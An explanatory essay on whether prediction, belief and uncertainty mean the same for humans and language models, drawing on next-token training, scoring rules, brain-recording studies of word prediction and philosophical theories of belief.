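# Whether prediction, belief and uncertainty mean the same for humans and machine learning systems

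## The three words and the question about them

The words prediction, belief and uncertainty describe things that happen in human minds. Researchers also apply them to machine learning systems, which are computer programs whose behaviour comes from fitting adjustable numbers to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Many neuroscientists describe the brain as predicting its sensory input. Engineers describe a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as predicting the next word. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether the words mean the same things for a person and a machine. This matters in practice because a doctor may act on a probability that such a system gives, and a safety researcher may want to know whether a system has beliefs that match its statements.

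*A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a comic dialogue by Jessica Hullman from January 2026, shows how hard the problem is to avoid. A speaker has given language models a series of medical decisions and wants to use their reported beliefs and their choices to infer how bad they consider different outcomes to be. The audience objects to the word "beliefs". The speaker offers "subjective distributions", and someone answers that "subjective" implies a person having experiences. The audience objects to "probability distribution" on the grounds that the numbers may not behave like real probabilities, and complains that "risk representations" is wrong because models do not feel things. The speaker then falls back on "pseudo-probability vectors", and later someone objects even to "states".

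The speaker has a serious argument. The beliefs people report vary with how they are asked, often break the laws of probability, and do not always explain what they go on to do. If those failings mean that a machine has no beliefs, they mean the same for many people. In the comments under the dialogue, one reader objected that "belief" invites the public to think of a program as a person. Hullman replied that she did not want the word applied casually either, but that the speaker faced a "genuine bind". Decision theorists conventionally call an agent's elicited probability distribution a belief distribution, and she had never seen anyone object when the agent was an idealised rational one.

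The study in the dialogue exaggerates real research only slightly. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for its probability distribution over the unknown facts and for its choice, then fit the cost function that best explains the choice. Other researchers keep the word "belief" but qualify it, as Freedman and Toni (2026) do in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*.

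### What each word means

In ordinary speech, a prediction is a claim about the future, such as a commuter's remark that the 8.15 will be late. In philosophy of science, a prediction is an observation that a hypothesis implies, whether or not anybody expects it, as Newton's mechanics implies the date of a comet's return. In statistics, a prediction is a fitted model's output for a case whose answer was not used to fit the model. Such a prediction need not be about the future, so a program can "predict" that a mole photographed in 2015 and since removed was malignant.

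In everyday English, "belief" often signals doubt. "I believe the pharmacy closes at six" is weaker than "it closes at six". Philosophers use the word more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines it as the attitude of taking something to be the case. This requires neither doubt nor reflection, so ordinary adults believe that they have heads. The object of the attitude is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses, and one person may fear the same proposition that another believes. In statistics and decision theory, a belief is a number or a set of numbers. A doctor's belief that a patient has pneumonia might be 0.3. Philosophers call such a degree of belief a credence and place it on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

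Computer scientists have added their own uses of "belief". *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton, 2023), written by an ethicist and a machine learning scientist, lists several, including belief networks, which are diagrams where each node stands for a proposition or variable and conditional probabilities give the strength of the links. In a footnote, the two say they do not fully agree. One reports that people in machine learning often take beliefs to be probability distributions, and the other asks what the distributions are about. The question is worth asking because a distribution over the next word of a text seems to be about words, while a distribution over diagnoses is about a patient.

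Uncertainty is first of all a feeling, such as the doubt that sends a traveller back to check the front door. Philosophers also use the word for a state that need not involve any feeling. Someone who gives a credence of 0.5 to a hidden coin having landed heads is uncertain even if she doesn't care how it landed. To a statistician, uncertainty is the spread of a distribution, as when a survey puts the average height in a town at 170 centimetres, give or take two. A spreadsheet can hold uncertainty in this sense, and nobody takes that to mean it feels uncertain. Some of the disagreement in the seminar arises because listeners take "risk" to mean a feeling when the speaker means a number.

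### Where a language model's probabilities come from

Training begins with a very large body of text, which software cuts into tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. The model is a network that, in large systems, contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. "Next-token prediction" means only that the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Suppose the text is "The patient has a high" and the next token is "fever". If the network gave "fever" a probability of 0.2, the training program computes a penalty of minus the logarithm of 0.2, called log loss or cross-entropy loss. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty and repeats the process on more text, covering trillions of tokens for the largest systems. To write something new, a program picks a token according to the network's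 probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

At this stage, a network can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further with examples or rewards, which is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they repeat the procedure above on sample conversations containing the kind of reply they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, and developers train a second network on those comparisons to score new replies. The training program then adjusts the first network's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers also use software to check some answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and reward the correct ones.

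A model can give two different numbers for the same question. When asked "Does this patient have pneumonia?", it computes a probability for the token "yes", which is the probability that "yes" comes next in the text. When asked how likely pneumonia is, it may write "30%". This written figure is an elicited probability, the number that a person or a model gives when asked how likely something is, and it is presented as the chance that the patient has pneumonia. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the two numbers agree, so anyone who makes a claim about what a model "believes" has to specify which number the claim is based on.

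### Judging a probability and acting on it

One test of a probability is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. But calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is calibrated but doesn't help residents decide which days to take an umbrella.

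A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her real credence. Squared error is the simplest case. If she states a probability *q* of rain, she pays (1 − *q*)² if it rains and *q*² if it stays dry. With a real credence of *p*, she expects to pay

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*².

The slope of this expression with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), which is zero only at *q* = *p*, where the expected penalty is lowest. With a credence of 0.7, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she says 0.7 and 0.30 if she says 1. If the penalties were the plain distances, 1 − *q* and *q*, instead of their squares, her expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 0.7 and 0.30 for saying 1, so she would do better by exaggerating.

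Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, which is relevant to one exchange in the seminar. An audience member objects that models cannot respond to incentives. The speaker answers that developers train them with scoring rules such as cross-entropy loss, but that post-training induces something different. Someone then suggests putting a proper scoring rule in the prompt, and the speaker doubts that this would work, since models do not experience rewards as people do. The speaker is right to separate the two cases. A training penalty changes the model's weights whether or not the model experiences anything. A penalty described in a prompt is more input text, and experiments are needed to find out whether it changes the answer. The scoring rule in training also applies to tokens, so it rewards good probabilities for what a document will contain next, which are not the same as good probabilities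 for whether a patient is ill.

Probabilities earn their keep in decisions. Suppose that failing to treat a patient who has a disease is nine times as bad as treating one who does not have it, and that a correct decision costs nothing. Give needless treatment a cost of 1 and a missed disease a cost of 9, and let *p* be the probability of disease. Treating then has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − *p*), and withholding treatment has an expected cost of 9 × *p*. Treating is the better choice when

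9*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* > 1/(1 + 9) = 10%.

The 10% decision threshold is the loss from treating needlessly divided by the sum of the losses from both errors. At a probability of 20%, the average loss is 1.8 from withholding treatment and 0.8 from treating. At 5%, the figures are 0.45 and 0.95, so it is better to wait.

A doctor who weighs the two errors this way and treats at a 15% probability of disease thinks the disease unlikely, so she does not believe, in the philosopher's sense, that her patient has it. We therefore can't infer her belief from her action without knowing how bad she considers each error. We can also use her probabilities and actions to infer how she weighs the errors. If she treats at 12% and withholds treatment at 8%, her threshold lies somewhere between, so she considers a missed disease roughly 7 to 12 times as bad as a needless treatment. Hullman's speaker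 wants to make this inference about language models, but it works only if the probability a model states is the one that determines its choice. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents? (2026)* describes checking that assumption by collecting a probability and a diagnostic action together, then testing whether any rational agent could have held that probability and acted that way.

### Same thing, loan word or shared job

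The philosopher Carrie Figdor gives the most permissive answer. Biologists report that neurons prefer, that plants and fruit flies decide, and that bacteria communicate linguistically. *On the proper domain of psychological predicates* (Figdor, 2014) argues that readers should take such reports literally by default, a view she calls Literalism. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of her 2018 book, *Pieces of Mind*, she holds that "predict" refers to the same kind of action whether a child, a dog, a pea plant or a neuron performs it. She compares this to vision, which people understand from their own case but which other animals really have too, even if their eyes are very different from ours.

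Figdor's Literalism holds that sentences such as "neurons predict" can be true or false in the same sense as sentences about people, though she allows in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* that they might all turn out false. She also regards the present restriction to living things as an empirical matter, and thinks advances in artificial intelligence may well remove it. Her critics think the words have changed meaning when applied beyond people. *What do plants and bacteria want? (2020)* argues that most of these uses extend older senses of the words, possibly senses that concern only outward behaviour. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor replies that opponents who see a separate, technical sense must find a principled way to distinguish that sense from the ordinary one without assuming what is in dispute.

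That is a fair demand, but whether it is met would not settle much about machines. Literalism is a view about how to interpret "the model predicts" and leaves open whether the sentence is true. According to the same review, Figdor does not explain what predicting is, and without an explanation, nobody can inspect a language model to find out whether it predicts.

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized what he called the wishful mnemonic, a name such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL that a programmer gives to a piece of a program. A programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he ought to show. McDermott advised calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone, including the programmer, is still convinced that it does some part of understanding. Mitchell (2021) quotes the passage at length in *Why AI is Harder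 Than We Think* and finds the habit still common. For example, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, said of one match that the program "thought it would win" only towards the end. Researchers also name tests after the skills they hope to measure, such as reading comprehension, and high scores then lead to headlines about machines reading better than people.

Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, add that the borrowing goes both ways. Artificial intelligence took "learning", "memory" and "neuron" from the sciences of mind and brain, along with a design for artificial agents called "belief-desire-intention". Those sciences took "encoding", "channel" and "information processing" from computing and information theory. One of Floridi and Nobre's examples is "attention", which in brain science means giving priority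 to signals that matter for guiding behaviour in the current context. In a language model, it means a calculation that assigns numerical weights to the words of a text. They class these as remotely related meanings of one word, or possibly as two words that share a spelling, like a river bank and a savings bank.

They do not expect usage to change, but they take hope from the history of "horsepower". James Watt wanted to sell steam engines to people who used horses. He worked out that a horse at a mine could lift about 33,000 pounds by one foot in a minute, and he rated his engines in that unit. Today the word misleads nobody about what is inside an engine. But the example supports less than they want, because power is the same physical quantity in a horse and in an engine. That is why the comparison was useful to Watt's customers. The fact that "belief" is a borrowed word does not settle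 whether it names something humans and machines share, as "horsepower" does for horses and engines, or two different things, as "bank" does.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, who coined the name "artificial intelligence", distinguishes whether ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate from whether it is useful, two questions that the seminar treats as one. The ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand the machine, predict its behaviour or repair it. His example is a simple thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting and on when it is a degree below. He ascribes to it only three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. The thermostat has no opinion about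 who won the battle of Waterloo, no beliefs about its own beliefs, and no understanding of the concept "too cold", whose structure belongs to human language. McCarthy concedes that people can understand thermostats without ascribing beliefs to them, but he chose the example because its simplicity makes clear what the ascription involves.

McCarthy's criteria for ascribing beliefs to a machine were stricter than the example suggests. The beliefs should include some of their own obvious consequences, change sensibly with new observations, and be as consistent as possible. They should explain the machine's behaviour as a pursuit of its goals, and match what it asserts unless there is reason to ascribe a goal that involves lying. Fewer beliefs are better than more, so a stone, which does nothing that needs explaining, should be given none. McCarthy also insisted on ascribing mental qualities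 one at a time, and declined to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities". By that standard, a machine might have beliefs but no feelings, or might predict without believing anything.

Ma and Valton reach a similar position by comparing beliefs to hard drives. Some hard drives contain spinning metal platters and others silicon chips, but both count as hard drives because of what they do for the computer. Likewise, something is a belief because of the part it plays in an agent's reasoning and action. They suspect that their argument would lose little if a sceptic insisted on "belief-like states" instead.

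Looking for a shared role turns the audience's complaint into questions that evidence can help answer. In a person, a belief responds to evidence, combines with other beliefs and guides choices, as the doctor's credence does when it crosses 10%. A prediction gives a person something to correct in light of experience. Uncertainty, when it works well, leads people to find out more before they commit themselves. The question for each word is whether anything in the machine does the same job. McDermott's discipline still applies, which means describing the job with G0034 in place of the word and putting the word back only if the machine turns out to do that job. The machine may do only part of a job, or do the job of one word but not another.

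The answer then depends heavily on how one describes the job that believing, predicting or doubting does. A short description applies even to a thermostat. A description that requires feelings, a body or something to lose could exclude every present machine before anyone has run an experiment. Anyone who adds a requirement should therefore explain what would go wrong with a person's believing, predicting or doubting without it.

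## Prediction in brains and in language models

"Prediction" is the easiest of the three words to compare because engineers and neuroscientists each use it for an explicit calculation. Both calculations compare an expectation with an input to get an error. They differ in what they predict and in what the error changes, and neither is the same as a commuter's judgement that the 8.15 train will be late.

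### How a language model learns from the next word

A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. Softmax raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are all positive and add up to 1.

Suppose the text is "She put the kettle on and made a cup of" and the next word in the document is "tea". If the network gave "tea" a probability of 0.6, the log loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. If it gave "tea" only 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The loss is zero when the network gives the actual next word a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

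The training program uses the slope of this loss with respect to each token's score. For the token that actually came next, the slope is its probability minus 1. For every other token, the slope is the probability the network gave it. The program moves each score in the direction opposite to its slope, so "tea", the token that came next, gets an upward push of 0.4 if the network had given it a probability of 0.6, and 0.9 if the network had given it 0.1. "Coffee" and every other token get a downward push equal to their own probability. Since the scores come from the weights, the program works backwards through the network to find how much each weight contributed, and changes each one slightly.

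This procedure teaches the network to match each word's probability to how often that word follows, rather than to pick a single word. Suppose that "tea" follows in six out of ten documents that read this way, and "coffee" in the other four. A network that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67, while one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.98. No network can average less than 0.67, because the text so far does not determine which drink she made.

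People disagree about how much a network must know to predict the next token well. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of AI, describes a transcript in which a physics professor thinks silently before answering a student's question. The page argues that a system has to predict the thinking to predict the answer, and that this requires knowledge of physics. The argument works for a system that can predict a new answer the first time it appears. But a network can also lower its average log loss a long way by learning grammar, the professor's style and the phrases that physicists repeat, so a low loss alone doesn't show how much physics it has learned.

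### When the output is also a choice

Before post-training, a language model's probability of 0.6 for "tea" is a forecast of how similar documents continue. Post-training with reinforcement learning changes this because the reward depends on how well a reply scores, and there is no original document whose next token a forecast could match.

If Anyone Builds It illustrates the result with a dirty joke. The most likely ending is a swear word, and ChatGPT may well be able to predict it. But its developers have trained it not to swear, so it often gives a different punchline. The low probability it assigns to the swear word therefore no longer reflects how often such jokes end that way.

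For a post-trained model, a token's probability is partly a forecast of text and partly a tendency to say certain things. When someone asks a model whether a patient has pneumonia, the probability of "yes" could be low because similar medical texts usually continue with "no", or because developers rewarded the model for avoiding flat diagnoses. One cannot distinguish these explanations from the probability alone.

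### Expectation, input and weighted error in the brain

Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the prediction error to correct itself. Samara (2026) explains in *Predict this* that these theories often describe perception as inference under a generative model, a structured set of assumptions about how hidden causes produce sensory signals. The prediction error is the difference between the expected signal and the one that arrives. How much the error changes the brain's estimate depends on precision, a measure of reliability that statisticians define as 1 divided by the variance.

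Imagine a woman reaching for a glass on a dark shelf. She remembers it as 10 centimetres from the edge, but her fingertips brush something that suggests 14. Give her memory a precision of 1 and her sense of touch a precision of 3. The estimate that makes the best use of both is their average, weighted by precision:

(1 × 10 + 3 × 14) / (1 + 3) = 52 / 4 = 13.

She gets the same result, 13, if she starts at 10 and revises by three quarters of the error of 4. If memory had a precision of 3 and touch a precision of 1, she would revise by only a quarter of the error and arrive at 11. In fuller versions of the theory, many layers of the brain do this at once, each predicting the activity of the layer below. According to active inference, she can also reduce the error by moving.

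A language model in training also has an expectation, an input and an error. But the training program does not estimate how reliable the input is. If the document has "tea", then "tea" was the next word, whereas a touch in the dark can mislead. The woman's error immediately revises her estimate of where the glass is, and may also leave a lasting trace in her brain. A language model's error, by contrast, changes its weights, which affects how it handles other texts later. When somebody chats with a finished model, usually no program computes a log loss. Finally, the brain in this example estimates the present position of the glass that caused the signal, and much of what these theories call prediction is likewise not about the future.

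Neither a reader's brain nor a language model makes a deliberate forecast when it predicts the next word. A person who considers whether it will rain tomorrow chooses the question, can give reasons for her answer and knows she has made a forecast, but a reader who briefly expects the word "tea" may do none of these things. A language model comes closest to a deliberate forecast when someone asks it for a probability and it writes an answer, which it produces by computing many token probabilities in a row.

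### Recording a brain before the word arrives

There is good evidence that context makes words easier to process. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) analyses a set of test sentences in which the same word follows different openings, such as "glasses" after "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear" and after "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear". Across the set, people guessed the word about 91% of the time after the most helpful openings and about 1% of the time after the least helpful. People generally read a word faster when it is predictable, and brain activity about 400 milliseconds after a word appears is stronger when the word is surprising. But these effects occur after the word has appeared, so they might show that the brain had predicted "glasses", or only that "glasses" is easy to fit into a sentence about bad eyesight.

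To separate the two, researchers looked for signs of a word in the brain before the listener heard it. The best-known attempt is *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022). Nine people with epilepsy, who had electrodes on their brains, listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers represented each word by an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. They fitted linear equations to estimate each electrode's activity from the embedding at many moments before and after the word began, then tested the equations on words left out of the fitting. The estimates correlated with the real activity more than expected by chance from as early as 800 milliseconds before the word began.

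Goldstein and colleagues also looked at the words that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, guessed wrongly. Brain activity matched the wrong guess before people heard the word, and matched the word they heard afterwards. They concluded that both brains and language models constantly predict the next word and then compare the prediction with the word that arrives.

In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) found a simpler explanation, which is that neighbouring words carry information about each other. Anyone who knows that the present word is "Holmes" can guess that the previous one was "Sherlock". An equation given the embedding of "Holmes" can therefore estimate brain activity from a moment earlier, when the listener was still hearing "Sherlock", even if the listener was not predicting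 the next word.

They first reproduced the original result with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Three people had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes, about 86,000 words, and 27 others had listened to an hour of stories. In the three long recordings, the equation also did better before predictable words than before unpredictable ones, which researchers had taken as a further sign of prediction. The correlation was higher by only 0.004, 0.006 and 0.011 in the three listeners, or 17%, 25% and 46% of its value for unpredictable words.

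They then replaced the brain data with speech audio and word embeddings, neither of which can predict anything. They used each word's embedding to estimate the sound of the speech just before it and, separately, the embeddings of the words before it. Both estimates were better than chance, and in natural speech both were more accurate for predictable words. The effect in the sound remained when they removed repeated word pairs, and also when they subtracted from each embedding whatever the previous word's embedding could explain. The same pattern in a brain therefore cannot by itself show that the brain is predicting.

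The results from the 27 listeners support this explanation. They heard computer-generated speech, and neither their brain activity nor the sound of the speech showed a reliable advantage for predictable words. Schönmann and colleagues also found the pattern when they ran their controls on the podcast that Goldstein's patients heard, although they did not reanalyse the patients' recordings. They suggest that recordings from electrodes on the brain, which are less noisy than MEG, might still show effects beyond what the stimulus alone explains. The result about GPT-2's wrong guesses is harder to dismiss, but it may have a similar source. GPT-2 computes a guess from the preceding words, so even a wrong guess carries information about words the listener has just heard.

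Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024) ran a different test in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*. If the brain activates a word in advance, activity before the word should resemble the activity the word itself produces. Using the podcast recordings and ten hours of MEG, they fitted their equation to activity about 300 milliseconds after each word began, then applied it to earlier moments. It worked only in a narrow window just before the word, which accounted for at most 400 milliseconds of the earlier signal. Even that overlap disappeared when they removed the part of the earlier activity that later activity could explain, though most of the signal before the word remained. Adding the next word's embedding to the equation helped only once people had heard that word, while adding the previous word's embedding helped throughout. The clearest trace in the brain activity was therefore of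 words people had already heard.

In *Prediction, syntax and semantic grounding in the brain and large language models* (March 2026), Kölbl, Rampp and colleagues used MEG and scalp electrodes (EEG) to record the brain activity of 29 German speakers as they listened to about 50 minutes of a science fiction audiobook. The average responses of the first 19 people resembled those of the other ten. In the EEG, a significant negative peak began before nouns, adjectives and proper names, but not before verbs. In the MEG, only nouns had a significant peak around the start of the word.

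Kölbl and colleagues also gave the text to Llama 3.2, a language model from Meta. It assigned nouns a higher average probability than the other three word classes, which fits the MEG result but not the EEG result, where adjectives and names had peaks like those of nouns. The researchers therefore suggest that the brain and the model may use different mechanisms. They describe the early brain activity as a kind of readiness, not prediction error.

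The study's design allows other explanations. Adjectives and articles often come just before nouns, so the average activity before a noun includes the response to those words. The researchers also kept only signals of one to four cycles a second, using a filter that can make a response appear to start earlier than it did. A peak that starts shortly before a word could therefore partly be the response to the word itself.

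In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary on Schönmann's work, Antonello (2026) calls the explanation based on dependencies in language the "mirage" pathway. He asks for experiments that intervene on the causes, because correlations between embeddings and brain activity cannot show what computation produced them. For now, the recordings do not establish that the brain forms a guess about each word before hearing it. Schönmann and colleagues think language processing is predictive, but they base that view on older evidence from reading times and responses after the word.

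### People and models guess the next word

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess the next token in stretches of web text, on a website that revealed each answer before asking for the next guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the participants averaged 29% correct. GPT-3, a large model OpenAI released in 2020, got 56% right, and a model with about a thousandth as many weights beat every participant. Practice helped little, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

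Many tokens are fragments of words, which are awkward for people to predict. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They also wanted to compare probabilities, not just best guesses, but people can't write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens. So they showed 54 people two candidate tokens, one real and one from GPT-2, and asked how likely each was to be the real one.

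Shlegeris and colleagues used the players' answers to estimate perplexity, which converts average log loss into a number of equally likely options. A loss of 2.30 corresponds to a perplexity of 10, equivalent to guessing at random among ten tokens. People did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2. The researchers concede that part of this gap is probably due to people being bad at putting numbers on their expectations, and some players found the scoring hard to follow.

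Still, people wrote far more coherent text than GPT-2 did. The researchers point out that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor must assign the right probability to every plausible one. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that a system can guess tokens better than people and still plan badly, and that language models' wider general knowledge may distort the comparison.

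People and language models were more closely matched on spoken stories. Goldstein and colleagues had 50 people guess all 5,113 words of a podcast, and the average person got 28% right. The most common human guess was right for about 37% of words and GPT-2's guess for about 36%, with both right for 27.6%. The share of people who guessed a word correctly also correlated strongly with the probability GPT-2 gave that word, at 0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

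Later work finds a weaker match between people's predictions and those of language models. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares human completions of 3,085 sentence openings, at least 100 for each, with predictions from Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text. The best model's probabilities had a correlation of about 0.49 with the shares of people who chose each word. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people and the model both favoured words such as "swarm" and "bee". But when 75% of people chose the same word, the model gave it a probability of only about 0.25. Larger models came closer to people's answers, though they too spread their probability more thinly than people did.

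Jacobs and Grobol describe this as apparent miscalibration. That may be unfair, because the model is trained to match what writers put next, not the first word that comes to mind when a psychologist shows someone half a sentence. 75% of people could answer with the same word even though writers use it far less often in that position.

People's guesses may not be the best measure of their own quick expectations. Nair and Oh tested whether the share of people who guess a word or the probability GPT-2 gives it better predicts how long readers spend on it. GPT-2's probabilities did better on four of six measures of reading time, with no significant difference on the other two. Part of the reason is that with fewer than 100 guesses per word, researchers cannot distinguish a word that people would choose once in a thousand times from one they would choose once in a million. Nair and Oh note that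 a considered answer may also draw on different mental processes from the rapid expectations of reading. If so, asking people to guess tests their deliberate forecasts, not the process that predictive processing describes.

Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-2, and this has made them less useful for modeling human readers. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025), a review of this research, reports that until around 2022, models that predicted text more accurately also matched human reading times more closely. Since then, more accurate models have matched them less closely, because text that is hard for people is easier for the models to predict. For example, a large model gives "Tupelo" a high probability after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but many readers don't expect it. Readers also stumble over "The old man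 the boat", where "man" is the verb, while the models' probabilities imply only mild difficulty.

Oh and Linzen attribute this to memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion, about 150,000 times as many. A model can also look back at thousands of earlier words without forgetting any, and restricting that access improves the match with human reading times. In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, however, larger models predicted recorded brain activity better, up to a size of about 7 billion weights. A model's representations of words may thus relate well to brain activity even when the words it gives low probability are not the ones people find surprising.

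### Is "next-token predictor" a description of training or of thought?

People who doubt that language models think often call them mere next-token predictors. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) replies that this confuses the process that shapes a system with the thinking that results. Evolution shaped humans for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. Evolution also gave people brains, which he says learn by predicting the next piece of sensory input. He compares AI companies to evolution and next-token prediction to the brain's learning process. In both cases, he argues, the process builds a model of the world and ordinary thinking, which do not resemble the process itself.

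Alexander supports this with a study by researchers at Anthropic of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model represented the number of characters already in the line as a position on a coiled curve in a six-dimensional space, and compared numbers by rotating such curves. It was therefore doing more than looking up how often a break follows the last token. A line break is itself a token, so this task is purely next-token prediction, but calling it that doesn't explain how the network does it.

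This part of his argument is sound, and it shows that being trained to predict tokens does not rule out thinking. It does not show that a language model thinks. Training to predict tokens could produce a rich model of the world or a large collection of shortcuts, and researchers have to look inside the network to find out which it produced. Calling the network a next-token predictor is still accurate, since it outputs a probability for every possible next token, but for a post-trained model this describes only part of what it was trained to do.

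The human side of the comparison depends on predictive processing being true, which Alexander largely takes for granted. The recordings described above do not show next-word prediction, though the theory covers far more than words. Samara objects more generally that researchers often use the theory's vocabulary so loosely that almost any result fits. "Prediction" might refer to a sensation, an action or an outcome, and researchers can invoke precision after the fact to explain why an effect went one way rather than the other. In her example, one account of anxiety holds that anxious people give too much precision to their expectations of threat, and another holds that they give too little to signals from their own bodies.

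The dark shelf example shows why an overly strong memory and a weak sense of touch are hard to tell apart. Suppose a second woman also remembers the glass at 10 and feels it at 14, but estimates that it is at 11 instead of 13. Her memory may have a precision of 9 instead of 1, which gives (9 × 10 + 3 × 14) / 12 = 11, or her touch may have a precision of one third instead of 3, which also gives 11. An experimenter could distinguish the two by adding another cue that indicates 14 with a precision of 3. Her estimate should rise to only 11.6 if her memory is too strong, but to 13.1 if her touch is weak.

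Samara asks researchers to state, before they collect data, what the brain is predicting and over what time, how they will measure the error, which kind of uncertainty matters, how the brain reduces the error, and what result would favour a rival explanation. The claim that "the brain predicts its next sense-datum" specifies none of these things. Most of them can be stated exactly for language models, because engineers chose the target and the penalty.

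Alexander calls sensory prediction a close but not exact analogue of next-token prediction. Sensory input arrives continuously and changes when the person moves, while tokens come from a fixed list and appear in text that was mostly written by people. A person who misjudges where a glass is can correct the error by reaching for it, but a network that predicts text is corrected against what somebody wrote, whether or not it is true. If most documents that begin a certain sentence finish it with a common medical mistake, the network lowers its log loss by giving that mistake a high probability.

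## What philosophical theories of belief say about machines

A network can give a common medical mistake a high probability without believing it, just as an editor who knows a writer's bad habits can predict his errors without sharing them. Philosophers disagreed about what turns a prediction into a belief long before language models existed, and they still do. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces the present disputes about these systems to deeper ones about the nature of language and cognition.

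Functionalists define a belief by its causes and effects, as Ma and Valton do when they compare beliefs to hard drives. For example, a woman may believe that the pharmacy closes at six because she read it on the door. Because of this belief, she will say so if a neighbour asks, can work out that the pharmacy will be shut at seven, and sets off at half past five if she needs tablets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers often count asserting what one believes among the effects.

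Most theories of belief are compatible with functionalism, but they differ over how much having a belief depends on what is inside the believer. This difference matters more for machines than for people, because a person who behaves like a believer nearly always has the inner workings and feelings associated with belief as well.

### Belief as something stored inside

Representationalists hold that believing something requires an inner state that represents it and is available for reasoning and action. When the woman read the sign, she stored a representation of the closing time, which later helped cause her to go out at half past five.

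Jerry Fodor thought that people store beliefs as sentences in an inner language of thought. One of his reasons was that anyone who can think that Anna phoned Ben can also think that Ben phoned Anna, which makes sense if thoughts have parts that can change places. Fred Dretske's account of representation requires less. He held that a system represents a condition when it has a part whose function is to enter a certain state only if that condition holds. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and, in the northern hemisphere, guide them down from surface water, where the oxygen is toxic to them. On Dretske's account, the magnets represent the direction of safer water. He did not think the bacteria had beliefs, though, because he thought a believer needs many such systems working together, acquired partly by learning.

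Like the bacteria, a thermostat falls short of belief on Dretske's account. An old-fashioned thermostat contains a metal strip whose function is to bend as the room cools, so the strip represents the temperature in Dretske's sense. But the strip hasn't learned anything, and the thermostat has no other representations to combine with "too cold". Dretske thinks how much more it would need depends on where we draw the boundary of the word "belief".

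The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet five conditions drawn from different theories of representation. To represent something, an inner state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in recognisable reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and come from a process of selection.

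Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or a description of the board. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate program that takes the network's internal activity and guesses whether each of the 64 squares is black, white or blank. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time, but it might have learned the rules itself and worked out the position from a trace of the moves. To test whether the network uses a representation of the board, the researchers edited the activity that seemed to represent a square, and the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

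For reasoning, Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study of when GPT-4 would call an object a mop. As with people, its answers depended more on the object's form and how it was used than on why it was made. For structure, they cite tests in which GPT-3 saw examples of north and east on a grid of numbers and could then identify south and west. For selection, they argue that training keeps weights that reduce the loss, much as evolution keeps traits that help an animal survive. Training adjusts weights in a chosen direction, whereas mutation is random, but they see no reason why this difference should matter to what a state represents.

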